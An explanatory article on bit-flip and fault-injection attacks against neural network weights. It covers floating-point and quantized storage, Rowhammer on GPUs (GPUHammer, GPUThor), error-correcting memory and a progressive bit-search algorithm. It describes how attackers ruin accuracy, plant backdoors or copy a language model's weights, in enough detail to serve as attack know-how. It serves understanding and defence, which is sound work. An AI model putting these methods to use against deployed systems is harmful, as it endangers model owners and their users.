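# Bit-flip and fault-injection attacks on neural network weights, and training to resist them

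## How weights are stored and what one flipped bit does to them

A bit-flip attack damages or subverts a trained neural network by changing a few of the bits that store its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker makes the hardware hold a wrong value, which engineers call fault injection, rather than retraining the network or sending it strange inputs. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one weight in which a single well-placed flip removed over 90 percent of the classifier's accuracy. Radiation or a chip running at too low a voltage can cause similar errors by accident, so research on the attack overlaps with engineering work on unreliable memory.

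A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine the output, including the biases, which a layer adds after multiplying. The networks in this literature have from about 20,000 to tens of billions of weights. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are wrong. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker can use the same gradient to look for the weights whose change would raise the loss most. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of test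 inputs it gets right. With ten equally common classes, a network with 10 percent accuracy is useless because it does no better than guessing, a level known as chance.

### Floating point

Developers usually train networks in floating point, which is scientific notation in base two. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

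A weight of 0.002 equals 1.024 × 2^−9, so its exponent field holds 118, or 01110110 in binary. The top bit of that field is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the field to 246 and the weight to 1.024 × 2^119, or about 6.8 × 10^35. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, use this case to illustrate why the top exponent bit accounts for most of the damaging flips. The layer multiplies its input by this number and adds the result to terms of ordinary size, which are then too small to affect the sum. In a weight from 1 up to 2, the same flip fills the exponent field with ones, the pattern for infinity and "not a number", and the arithmetic breaks down.

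The other 31 bits matter much less. Flipping the sign bit turns a weight of 0.002 into −0.002. Flipping the top mantissa bit gives about 0.003, and flipping the lowest one changes the weight by roughly 2 × 10^−10. The remaining exponent bits are mostly harmless too. For any magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, which covers most trained weights, the three exponent bits below the top one are already 1, so flipping them only shrinks the weight towards zero. Hong and colleagues, who worked this out, counted flips by direction in five classifiers and found that every damaging flip went from 0 to 1.

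Pranto and colleagues call a weight erratic if flipping one of its bits lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percent of its original value. Hong and colleagues found that 40 to 50 percent of the weights were erratic by this definition in nearly all the models they tested. The figure is close to half because of ReLU, a common layer function that replaces negative values with zero and so removes most of the effect of a very large negative weight. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative values through, the share of erratic weights in one small network rose from 50 to 99 percent.

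Two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, use half the memory of the 32-bit format. Float16 has five exponent bits, the top one worth 16, so flipping that bit in a small weight multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, and turns 0.002 into about 131. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models and found that specific exponent bits largely determined how severe the corruption was in float16. Bfloat16 keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format and cuts the mantissa to seven bits, so flipping its top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 2^128. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) describe bfloat16 as widely adopted for both training and running models, so many language models are exposed to the larger factor.

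### Integers with a scale factor

Floating-point weights cost memory and energy, so developers often quantize a finished network: they replace each weight with a small whole number and keep one scale factor for a whole group of weights. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, write the usual scheme for m-bit storage as

scale = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1), stored integer = weight / scale, made whole

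where q_max is the largest magnitude in the group. Multiplying the integer by the scale recovers the weight, give or take a rounding error. With 8 bits and a largest magnitude of 1.27, the scale is 0.01 and the weight 0.37 becomes the integer 37.

Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, while the top bit is worth −128. The integer 37 is therefore 00100101. Flip the top bit and the result is 37 − 128 = −91, so the weight becomes −0.91. Flip the lowest bit and the integer is 36, so the weight becomes 0.36. The same weight fares very differently in the other formats:

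| Format | Bits (sign / exponent / mantissa) | 0.37 after the worst single flip | Change from the lowest-bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 1.3 × 10^38 | 0.00000003 |
| Bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 1.3 × 10^38 | 0.002 |
| Float16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | about 24,000 | 0.0002 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | none: one signed integer | −0.91 | 0.01 |

Quantization limits how much one flip can change a weight far more tightly than floating point does. An 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127 whichever bit flips, and the worst flip moves it by half that range. In tests by Hong and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, quantizing the weights or reducing them to single bits cut the share of erratic weights from about 50 percent to between 1 and 2 percent.

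A bounded change in a weight can still do serious damage to the network. *SBFA* (2025), a study of single flips in language models, found 15 bits in Qwen3-4B that could each break the model when its weights were in bfloat16, and three when they were 8-bit integers. A jump of half the range is large for most weights, because the range is set by the largest weight in the group and the typical one is much smaller. The jump doesn't shrink at lower precision, because a 4-bit integer has fewer steps but each step is bigger. Stutz and colleagues compared the damage from flips with the rounding error from quantization. With rounding error alone, their 8-bit weights had a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 33.6 decibels. With 1 percent of the bits flipped at random, the ratio fell to −0.65 decibels, meaning that the errors were larger overall than the weights.

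The bound also doesn't cover a quantized network's scale factors, which are themselves stored numbers, often in 32-bit floating point. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, treats them as a separate target because corrupting one scale alters a whole group of weights. Newer 4-bit formats also use shared scales. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that in MXFP4, 32 weights share an eight-bit scale that is purely an exponent. Flipping the top bit of that scale multiplies or divides all 32 weights by 2^128.

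Quantization also gives less protection to biases, which common software keeps as 32-bit integers or in floating point because they take up little room and need precision. In a 32-bit integer, flipping bit k moves the value by 2^k steps, with k as high as 31, and the layer adds the same bias to every output of a channel. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in six quantized image and audio classifiers. The expected squared change in the network's raw output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical group of biases as for a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. In one of the networks, ResNet18, the median flip in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in the 8-bit weights didn't lower it at all. The 8-bit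 weights hold at least 90 percent of the stored bits in these networks, so a random flip will usually do little. An attacker has no reason to choose bits at random, so quantization protects less against attacks than against random faults.

### What an attacker wants and knows

The crudest kind of attack, called untargeted, aims to reduce accuracy to chance for every user. A targeted attack leaves the network working and changes its answer only on inputs the attacker has picked. Hong and colleagues found single bits in small classifiers that, when flipped, caused a chosen image to be assigned to a chosen wrong class while lowering overall accuracy by less than 5 percent. Guo and colleagues pursue the same aim in language models, giving the example of a model that names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly.

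A more ambitious attack is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small white square in the corner of a picture. In *FlipVLA* (2026), it is an ordinary object that makes a robot fail its task when the robot's camera sees it. The attacker doesn't have to choose which inputs to corrupt in advance, because they can add the trigger to any new input. An owner who tests the network on ordinary data will see normal accuracy.

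Bit flips can also raise the cost of running a model. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, flip bits so that a language model rarely produces the token that ends its answer. The answers stay largely sensible but become longer, and the customer pays for every extra word.

All these aims have counterparts in attacks that never touch the stored weights. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that lead an intact network to a wrong answer, and the attacker has to control the input each time. Data poisoning plants bad examples in the training set, which requires access before or during training. A bit-flip attack comes after training and any inspection of the finished network, and it alters the copy in memory that serves every user. Checking incoming data does little to help, because the input is normal. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026)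 makes this point about weight tampering in general. Backdoors are usually installed through poisoned training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) that backdoor poisoning requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. An attacker who installs the backdoor with bit flips doesn't need to control the training data.

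Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, with gray-box cases in between. In the bit-flip literature, white-box usually means knowing the architecture, weights and gradients, but not the training data. Lin and colleagues observe that many language models can be downloaded publicly, which lets anyone study an exact copy of the model a company is running. An attacker can also have partial knowledge of a model because it was built on one they can study. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), the attacker searches a language model for damaging bits and then tries the same positions in an image-and-text model built on top of it. Abumandour and colleagues assume even less knowledge, with an attacker who knows the architecture and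 the shapes of its parts but none of the weights.

An attacker's ability to choose which bit flips matters as much as knowledge of the weights. Hong and colleagues separate a surgical attacker, who can flip a bit at a chosen location, from a blind one, who can cause flips but cannot choose where. Against VGG16, a large image classifier with 32-bit weights, a surgical attacker who knows nothing about the weights can flip the top exponent bit of any one of them and has a 42.1 percent chance of doing serious damage. Hong and colleagues divide that chance by the 32 bit positions to get 1.32 percent per flip for a blind attacker. Knowing the weights does not improve the blind attacker's chance, because a blind attacker cannot act on the knowledge.

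### Random errors and chosen errors

A blind attacker's flips look much like accidents, and accidents have a simple standard model. Every stored bit flips independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate. A million 8-bit weights at p = 1 percent would suffer about 80,000 flips. For chosen errors, Stutz and colleagues let a white-box attacker flip at most ε bits, no more than one per weight, in order to push the loss as high as possible. The two models lead to different quantities:

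random errors: the average loss over flips drawn at rate p

chosen errors: the maximum loss over all sets of at most ε flips

For random errors in integer weights, the average disturbance has an exact formula. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, consider one neuron that multiplies inputs x_i by B-bit integer weights w_i and adds the products. The expected squared error in its output is

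p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ x_i² + p² × (Σ x_i(1 + 2w_i))²

When p is small, the first term usually dominates. For 8-bit weights the middle factor is 21,845, of which the top bit contributes 16,384, or three quarters. Floating point has no comparable fixed factor, because a flip in the exponent multiplies the weight by an amount that depends on which bit it hits. Bacellar and colleagues warn that real faults can cluster, as when a whole line of memory cells fails, and that the error can then exceed the prediction.

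Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million weights cut its accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Their own results show that one chosen flip can severely damage networks of similar size. Harmless bit positions vastly outnumber critical ones, so random flips usually do little damage, while a search can find the flips that do the most.

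Random and deliberate bit flips call for different defences, and a defence that works against one may not work against the other. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, and the common type can repair one flip per word, which is suitable for rare accidents. But if each bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping, Stutz and colleagues calculate that a 64-bit word has a 13.5 percent chance of containing two or more flips, and an attacker may deliberately put several in the same word. Developers can likewise train a network on random flips, which take little computation to generate, or on the worst flips a search can find, which take far more.

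## How attackers cause faults in memory and chips

A large network's weights usually sit in DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards. Each bit is stored in a cell, a tiny capacitor that is either charged or empty. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read one cell, the chip has to activate the whole row, which connects every cell in it to a buffer shared by the entire bank, so activating another row in the same bank closes the first.

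### Why accessing one row changes another

Charge constantly leaks out of the cells, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly by reading it and writing the same values back at full strength. Graphics memory does this at least every 32 milliseconds. Rowhammer activates a row repeatedly between two refreshes. Each activation lets a little charge escape from the neighbouring rows. One does no harm, but after thousands, the weakest cells in those rows have lost so much charge that the chip reads them as the opposite value. The next refresh writes that wrong value back at full strength, so the flip lasts until a program stores new data there.

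The attacking program accesses only its own rows. Ordinary memory protection checks which addresses a program uses, so it permits all of these accesses.

The number of activations needed for a first flip has dropped as manufacturers have packed smaller cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), which describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, cites published figures of 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for the low-power memory in phones. The figure for the card they attacked is about 12,000, according to the attack's website. Up to 500,000 activations of a bank's rows fit between two refreshes on that card, roughly forty times as many as the weakest cell requires.

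### Weak cells and where the data sits

Manufacturing leaves some cells slightly leakier than others, and only the leakiest flip before the next refresh. In *GDDRHammer*, a 2026 attack on graphics cards, Hu, Brown and colleagues found 379 flips in four banks of one card. Those banks hold about 4.3 billion bits, so roughly one cell in 11 million flipped.

A weak cell also flips in only one direction, because the disturbance drains charge and so can flip only a charged cell. A charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others, depending on how the designers wired them. On the card that Hu and colleagues tested, 347 of the flips went from 0 to 1 and 32 went from 1 to 0. That imbalance favours an attack on floating-point weights, because the damaging flips that Hong and colleagues counted in their classifiers all went from 0 to 1.

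An attacker can't flip any bit they choose in a network, because only weak memory cells flip, and manufacturing variations make their locations differ from chip to chip. The attacker first has to map the weak cells by hammering their own memory and recording which bits change. The map stays useful because many weak cells flip again when hammered again. The attacker then has to get the victim's data placed on a weak cell. The driver or operating system decides where data goes, often predictably, and an attacker can influence the choice by allocating and freeing memory at the right moments.

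The weak cell must also hold the right bit of the weight. Only one bit in a 16-bit floating-point weight is the top exponent bit, and it must hold the value from which the cell can flip. Hong and colleagues' surgical attacker, who can flip a bit at any chosen location, is thus an idealization. A real attacker has to choose from a list of weak cells, and comes closer to the ideal when the list is longer. The number of flips an attack can produce therefore matters even when one flip would be enough to ruin the network.

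### Refreshing the neighbours of busy rows

Chip makers responded to Rowhammer with targeted row refresh (TRR). A circuit in the memory chip samples or counts row activations and refreshes the neighbours of the most frequently activated rows ahead of schedule, which restores their charge before any bits flip. DDR4 and later computer memory has TRR, and GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, has something similar.

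The circuit can track only a few rows at a time, around 16 per bank in some designs. Attackers therefore access many decoy rows so that the rows doing the damage go untracked. Hu and colleagues recount that this trick made bit flips possible again on about 30 percent of the DDR4 modules in an earlier study. But all the rows in a bank share a limited number of activations, and those used on decoys don't disturb the victim row. Most of the progress described below came from finding ways to use fewer activations on decoys.

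Industry standards include two stronger defenses. One gives the memory extra time for refreshes when a bank has been busy, and the other keeps a count for every row, so decoys no longer help. When Lin and colleagues published *GPUHammer* in 2025, they knew of no commercial system that used either.

### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting memory instead repairs flips after they happen. It calculates extra bits, called check bits, from the data in each word. The common type can correct one flip in a word and detect two. It allows only patterns of data and check bits that differ from one another in at least four places. One flip leaves a word one bit away from the original pattern and at least three from any other valid pattern, so the circuit can correct it. Two flips can leave the word equally close to two valid patterns, so the circuit can detect the error but cannot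 recover the data. Three flips can leave the word one bit away from the wrong pattern. The circuit then treats the word as having one error, flips a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

For random errors, the earlier figure of 13.5 percent for a 64-bit word follows from the chance that each bit is wrong. If that chance is 1 percent and the errors are independent:

no flips: 0.99^64 = 52.56 percent

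one flip: 64 × 0.01 × 0.99^63 = 33.98 percent

two or more: 100 − 52.56 − 33.98 = 13.46 percent

The memory cannot correct about one word in seven. Most of these words have exactly two flips, which the memory can detect, but 2.7 percent of all words have three or more and may be silently miscorrected. The uncorrectable share rises to about 16 percent when flips in the eight check bits that usually accompany such a word are also counted.

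Error correction handles rare errors much better than frequent ones. At one error per million bits, only about one 64-bit word in 500 million has two or more errors. When errors are rare, the chance of a double error rises with the square of the error rate, so an attack that produces a hundred times as many flips produces about ten thousand times as many double errors. The first attacks on graphics cards produced far too few flips for double errors to matter.

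### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Large networks run mostly on graphics cards (GPUs). Desktop and workstation cards use GDDR memory, while many data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers. Hammering a GPU is harder than hammering an ordinary computer because each memory access takes about four times as long and refreshes are more frequent. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto overcame this by accessing memory from many threads in parallel, which raised the access rate about fivefold. They attacked an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, and found eight bit flips across four memory banks, with at least one in each. In their tests, a single flip was enough to ruin an image classifier. Error correction was switched off, but it would have repaired all eight flips because no two were in the same word.

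The eight flips came from a single card, which may have been unusual. Hu and colleagues ran the *GPUHammer* code on their own A6000 and got 11 flips in four banks. Their own method, which disturbs the victim row from both sides and times the accesses to avoid the refresh circuit, produced the 379 flips mentioned above in the same banks. They then tested 17 cards of this model, and 16 of them flipped. Among those 16, the number of flips per gigabyte ranged from 233 to 4,051, so a card's vulnerability is hard to predict from its model.

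*GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues), presented at the same 2026 conference, extended the attack to a common desktop card, the RTX 3060. The attack caused 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The third attack of that session, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), came from the Toronto group again and found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000.

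All three attacks targeted page tables rather than weights. The GPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations and to keep programs out of each other's data. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's own page table point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite the entries there and then read or write any location in the GPU's memory. In *GPUBreach*, only 9 of the 34 flips landed in a usable position, and Hu and colleagues report 9.2 percent for theirs.

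This makes one flip more useful to someone attacking a neural network, because they can then write any value to any weight and no longer depend on a weak cell lying under the right one. They can also read the weights. With *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights from the memory of a GPU shared with another user's process. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of the network and a few badly placed flips could therefore end up as a white-box attacker with full control.

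The same access lets an attacker damage the code that uses the weights instead of the weights themselves. Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that multiplies matrices. This reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80 percent to about 0.1 percent and changed the running time by less than 7 percent. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not detect this attack.

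All three attacks took over the host computer, but under different conditions. Many computers have an IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory that a device such as a GPU may access. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* took over the host only when the IOMMU was off. *GPUBreach* also worked with it on, by corrupting data that Nvidia's driver accepted from the GPU without checking. None of the attacks worked with error correction on.

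### GPUThor and error correction

In August 2026 the Toronto group published an attack that did. The earlier attacks had mostly activated the damaging rows and the decoys equally often. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked out how the GPU merges repeated accesses and how seldom its refresh circuit steps in, which allowed them to spend far more of the activations on the rows that do the damage. They hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank. With error correction off, the counts compare with the earlier attacks as follows:

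| Attack | Card | Flips found | Flips per bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 | 2 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 202 | 2.2 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 34 | 5.6 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 379 | 95 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 14,311 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 23,597 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 4,689 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 4,548 |

The teams used different cards and hammered for different lengths of time, so small differences in the table mean little, but the jump to *GPUThor* is far too large to explain that way. When Lin and colleagues ran the older *GPUHammer* method on the same four cards, it produced 22 flips on the A6000 and 658 on the A5000.

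At these rates, some flips land in the same word. Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but the *GPUThor* experiments indicate that it protects each 16-byte word with one byte of check bits. Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues counted 387 words with two flips and two words with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. Spreading 94,389 flips at random over the A5000's four banks should produce about 260 double flips, which is close to the number observed. So the attack doesn't need to aim two flips at one word, because it causes enough flips for some to share a word by chance. Earlier attacks caused too few to have a realistic chance of this.

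The group counted those double and triple flips with error correction switched off. They tested the attack against working error correction only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported a takeover with error correction enabled on all four cards, which is more than the experiments showed. The flip counts suggest that the A5000 would do worse than the A6000, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it would have one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes, but that is an extrapolation.

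On the A6000, the hammering caused 94 errors that the memory detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card and required a reset, which can take a cloud operator up to 20 minutes. The attack is therefore an effective way to shut down a shared GPU. Within 18 hours, the group had caused nine such errors in one bank, enough for the card to report itself as defective and qualify for replacement.

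There was also one triple flip. As the theory predicts, the card changed a fourth bit, logged a corrected error and kept running. If a weight had been stored there, the network would have used a wrong value with no warning.

Both silent and detected errors let attackers take control of the host computer. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. Attackers could use the detected errors because the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and a corrupted page table still worked during that time. This was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off, and 26 of the 94 errors were in suitable positions.

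Error correction still makes the attack much slower. A complete takeover of the A6000 took 1.1 minutes with error correction off, including the search for a usable flip, but the search alone took about four days with it on. Corrupting weights directly is even harder, because the whole campaign produced one silent error, at a location the attacker hadn't chosen, and the detected errors crashed the card.

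### Memory with no recorded flips

Researchers have tried and failed to cause flips in some types of GPU memory, and have reasoned that an attack would not work on others. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar report on their website that they saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM. Hu and colleagues saw none on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, a generation newer than the A6000. They list the memory on these cards as GDDR6X, although Nvidia sells the model with GDDR6. The *GPUThor* group's attack also failed on the cards it tested with HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6. The Next Web reports that Nvidia used the same access patterns and found no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e, a version of HBM.

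In the first assessment of the newest memory, Lin and colleagues inferred in 2025 that the H100, which has HBM3, and the RTX 5090, which has GDDR7, were not affected, because both memory types have error correction inside the chip that probably hides single flips. The Next Web says that the *GPUThor* team later found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper's discussion of its limits mentions only HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6.

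None of these memory types can be assumed immune. Lin and colleagues report that laboratory tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations, so the cells themselves can be disturbed. Attackers have also defeated the on-chip error correction in DDR5, the current type of computer memory. A low flip count can also mean that the attack was weak. The 2025 method flipped 23 bits on the A4000, while the 2026 method flipped over 18,000. Lin and colleagues suggest that different refresh circuits, and the stronger refresh standard in some GDDR6X chips, may explain why their attack failed there. If so, the protection depends on how well those circuits withstand attacks designed for them.

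### Nvidia's advice

After *GPUHammer*, Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which is off by default on the A6000. Turning it on uses 6.25 percent of the card's memory and slows some work by up to 10 percent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out cards of this family with error correction off by default.

Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026, after *GPUThor*. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among researchers, Nvidia advises owners to turn on error correction and the IOMMU together, choose data-centre products where security matters most, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. Error correction alone no longer counts as sufficient, and a driver update can't fully solve a hardware problem.

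Monitoring corrected errors is useful because an attack that causes double bit flips also causes many single ones, which the card corrects and counts. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Turning on the IOMMU may not stop an attacker from taking over the host. *GPUBreach* succeeded with it on, as did the version of *GPUThor* that used a silent error, although Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. More importantly for neural networks, the IOMMU protects the host's memory, not the GPU's, so an attacker who controls the page tables can change the weights in GPU memory even with the IOMMU on. Not sharing a GPU with strangers, and not running untrusted code on it, removes the access that all five attacks need.

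### Other ways to cause faults

Rowhammer gets most of the attention because the attacker only needs to be able to run a program. The other methods usually require more than that, and several of them corrupt a single calculation, such as a multiplication, which affects one answer, rather than a stored weight, which affects every answer until someone reloads the network.

Lowering the supply voltage makes transistors slower and memory cells less stable, so some cells return wrong values. Designers sometimes do this to save energy, which is the main reason Stutz and colleagues studied random bit errors. To lower the voltage, an attacker needs either physical access to the power supply or privileged software on a processor that lets software set the voltage. In a clock glitch, the attacker shortens one tick of the clock that paces the chip, so the circuit stores a result before it has finished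 calculating it. Attackers have little control over which bit goes wrong with either method, although they can time a glitch to disturb a chosen step of the calculation.

Lasers are far more precise. Light hitting a transistor generates a current, so a focused beam can flip a single memory cell or disturb a single instruction. The attacker has to possess the device, open its casing and expose the silicon, and the equipment is expensive. Lasers therefore threaten cameras, bank cards and other devices an attacker can obtain, but hardly threaten a server in a guarded building.

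Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the user can rewire, and some companies use them to run neural networks. If two customers share one FPGA, their circuits are separate but draw on the same power supply. One customer can load a circuit that suddenly draws a large current, which lowers the voltage across the chip and causes errors in the other's calculations or in weights on their way from memory. The attacker doesn't need physical access or any connection to the victim's circuit. A provider can avoid the problem by renting each FPGA to only one customer at a time.

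An attacker who controls the driver, the operating system or the firmware (the software built into a device) can overwrite weights without causing a physical fault, if that software has access to the memory that holds them. Row refresh doesn't prevent this, because no cell has lost its charge. Error correction doesn't help either, because the memory calculates new check bits to match whatever value a program writes. Checks on the weights themselves can reveal the change, provided that the attacker doesn't also control the software that runs those checks.

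## Finding the few bits that destroy accuracy

Fault injection gives an attacker a limited number of flips, and most flips do little damage. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, wrote the choice of bits as an optimization problem:

maximize the loss on a sample of inputs, over all versions of the weights that differ from the original in at most N bits

The attack is white-box and needs only a small sample of images. The experiments used 256 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 128 from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The images need no labels, because the attack treats the intact network's predictions as correct.

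Trying every combination of bit flips is impossible. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 93.5 million bits when its weights are 8-bit integers, and there are nearly 10^94 ways to choose 13 of them. Even testing single flips one by one takes too long in a large network. Hong and colleagues estimated that testing them all in VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days on their computers.

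### Floating-point weights need almost no search

For networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, the attacker does not need to search for damaging bits. Hong and colleagues showed this on eight small MNIST networks by flipping every bit of every weight and running the full set of test images after each flip. For five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit in 20,000 randomly chosen weights and measured accuracy on a sample of the images. They regard the results as conservative because testing one bit per weight can miss damaging flips in the other bits.

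Hong and colleagues found that 42.1 percent of the weights in VGG16 were erratic, as were 47.3 percent in AlexNet, 47.8 percent in ResNet50 and 49.0 percent in DenseNet161. InceptionV3 had the lowest share, 40.8 percent, but the share was 46.5 percent without the extra classifiers that are used only in training. Doubling the width of a small network's layers left the share at 50 percent, so the wider network had more erratic weights. In a version of AlexNet for CIFAR-10, they counted 1,185,964 damaging flips in 1,185,957 erratic weights, or almost one bit per weight. An attacker who flips the top exponent bit of a random weight, and tries again with another if nothing happens, will soon damage the network's accuracy.

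Quantized networks are much harder to break this way. Hong and colleagues found no erratic weights in an 8-bit version of LeNet5, a small digit classifier. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker usually has to find several bits that destroy accuracy when flipped together.

### What the gradient predicts

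The gradient gives the attacker a quick estimate of what any flip will do:

rise in loss ≈ gradient of the weight × change in the weight

Flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight changes the weight by the bit's place value times the scale factor, up or down, so the attacker needs only one gradient calculation to estimate how flipping each of ResNet-18's 93.5 million bits would affect the loss. A flip is worth considering only if it moves the weight in the direction that raises the loss.

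A network with three weights shows how well this works. The weights a, b and c are 8-bit integers with a scale of 0.01, the inputs are 2 and 3, and the correct answer is a positive score:

score = 2a + c × max(0, 3b)

loss = ln(1 + e^(−score))

Let a = 0.60, b = −0.20 and c = −0.90. Since 3b is negative, the max function (a ReLU) outputs zero. The score is 1.20 and the loss is 0.26. The gradient of the loss is −0.463 with respect to a and zero with respect to b and c, because a slight change in either b or c leaves the ReLU's output at zero.

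For a small change the estimate is good. Flipping the bit worth 4 in weight a turns the stored 60 into 56, and the weight falls by 0.04. The estimated rise in loss is −0.463 × −0.04 = 0.0185, and the actual rise is 0.0191. Flipping the top bits gives a different picture:

| Weight | Stored integer | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 → −68 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| b | −20 → 108 | 0 | 1.62 |
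| c | −90 → 38 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for a is less than half the true value because the loss climbs more steeply as the score falls. The estimate for b is zero, although flipping b does the most damage of the three. The flip switches the ReLU on, and the large negative weight c then lowers the score to −1.72. The estimate misses this because the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the weights. Real attacks average the gradient over many images, which helps because a ReLU that is off for one image is often on for another. Even so, the estimate only helps pick promising bits, and the attacker has to run the altered network to learn a flip's actual effect.

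### Progressive bit search

The method that Rakin and colleagues proposed, progressive bit search, combines the two. Each round adds one flip:

1. Run the sample images through the network and calculate the gradient of every bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, flip it, measure the loss on the sample and restore the bit.
3. Compare the losses, and permanently flip the bit that gave the highest one.
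4. Start again with the altered network, until accuracy reaches chance or the flips run out.

A network with 50 layers thus needs one gradient calculation and about 50 trial runs per flip. The gradient of a bit is the weight's gradient multiplied by the bit's place value, so the ranking favours the top bits. The search is greedy, taking the best flip it finds in each round. It can therefore miss a pair of bits that do great damage together but little alone, so its counts are upper limits on the number of flips an attacker needs.

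Rakin and colleagues counted the bit flips needed to push 8-bit networks below 0.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1 percent. The median over five trials was 17 flips for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet-18, and 11 for both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 started at 75.8 percent accuracy, and the 11 flips changed only one in every 18.6 million of its bits.

Lower-precision weights gave no clear protection. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, a small network, fell to chance accuracy after 7 to 17 bit flips with 8-bit weights and 7 to 12 with 4-bit weights. Some larger networks needed a few more flips at 4 bits than at 8, but results varied too much between trials on each network to show a trend.

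Accuracy stops falling at chance because the same altered weights process every image. Rakin and colleagues describe the ruined network as a random output generator. Stutz and colleagues observed, more specifically, that the attack tends to make the network assign every image to a single class, which gives the same accuracy as guessing when the classes are equally common.

Rakin and colleagues also found that 20 flips in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network cut accuracy to 10 percent, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85 percent. They suggest that each later layer amplifies an early error. In ResNets, however, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across the layers.

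### Choosing all the flips together

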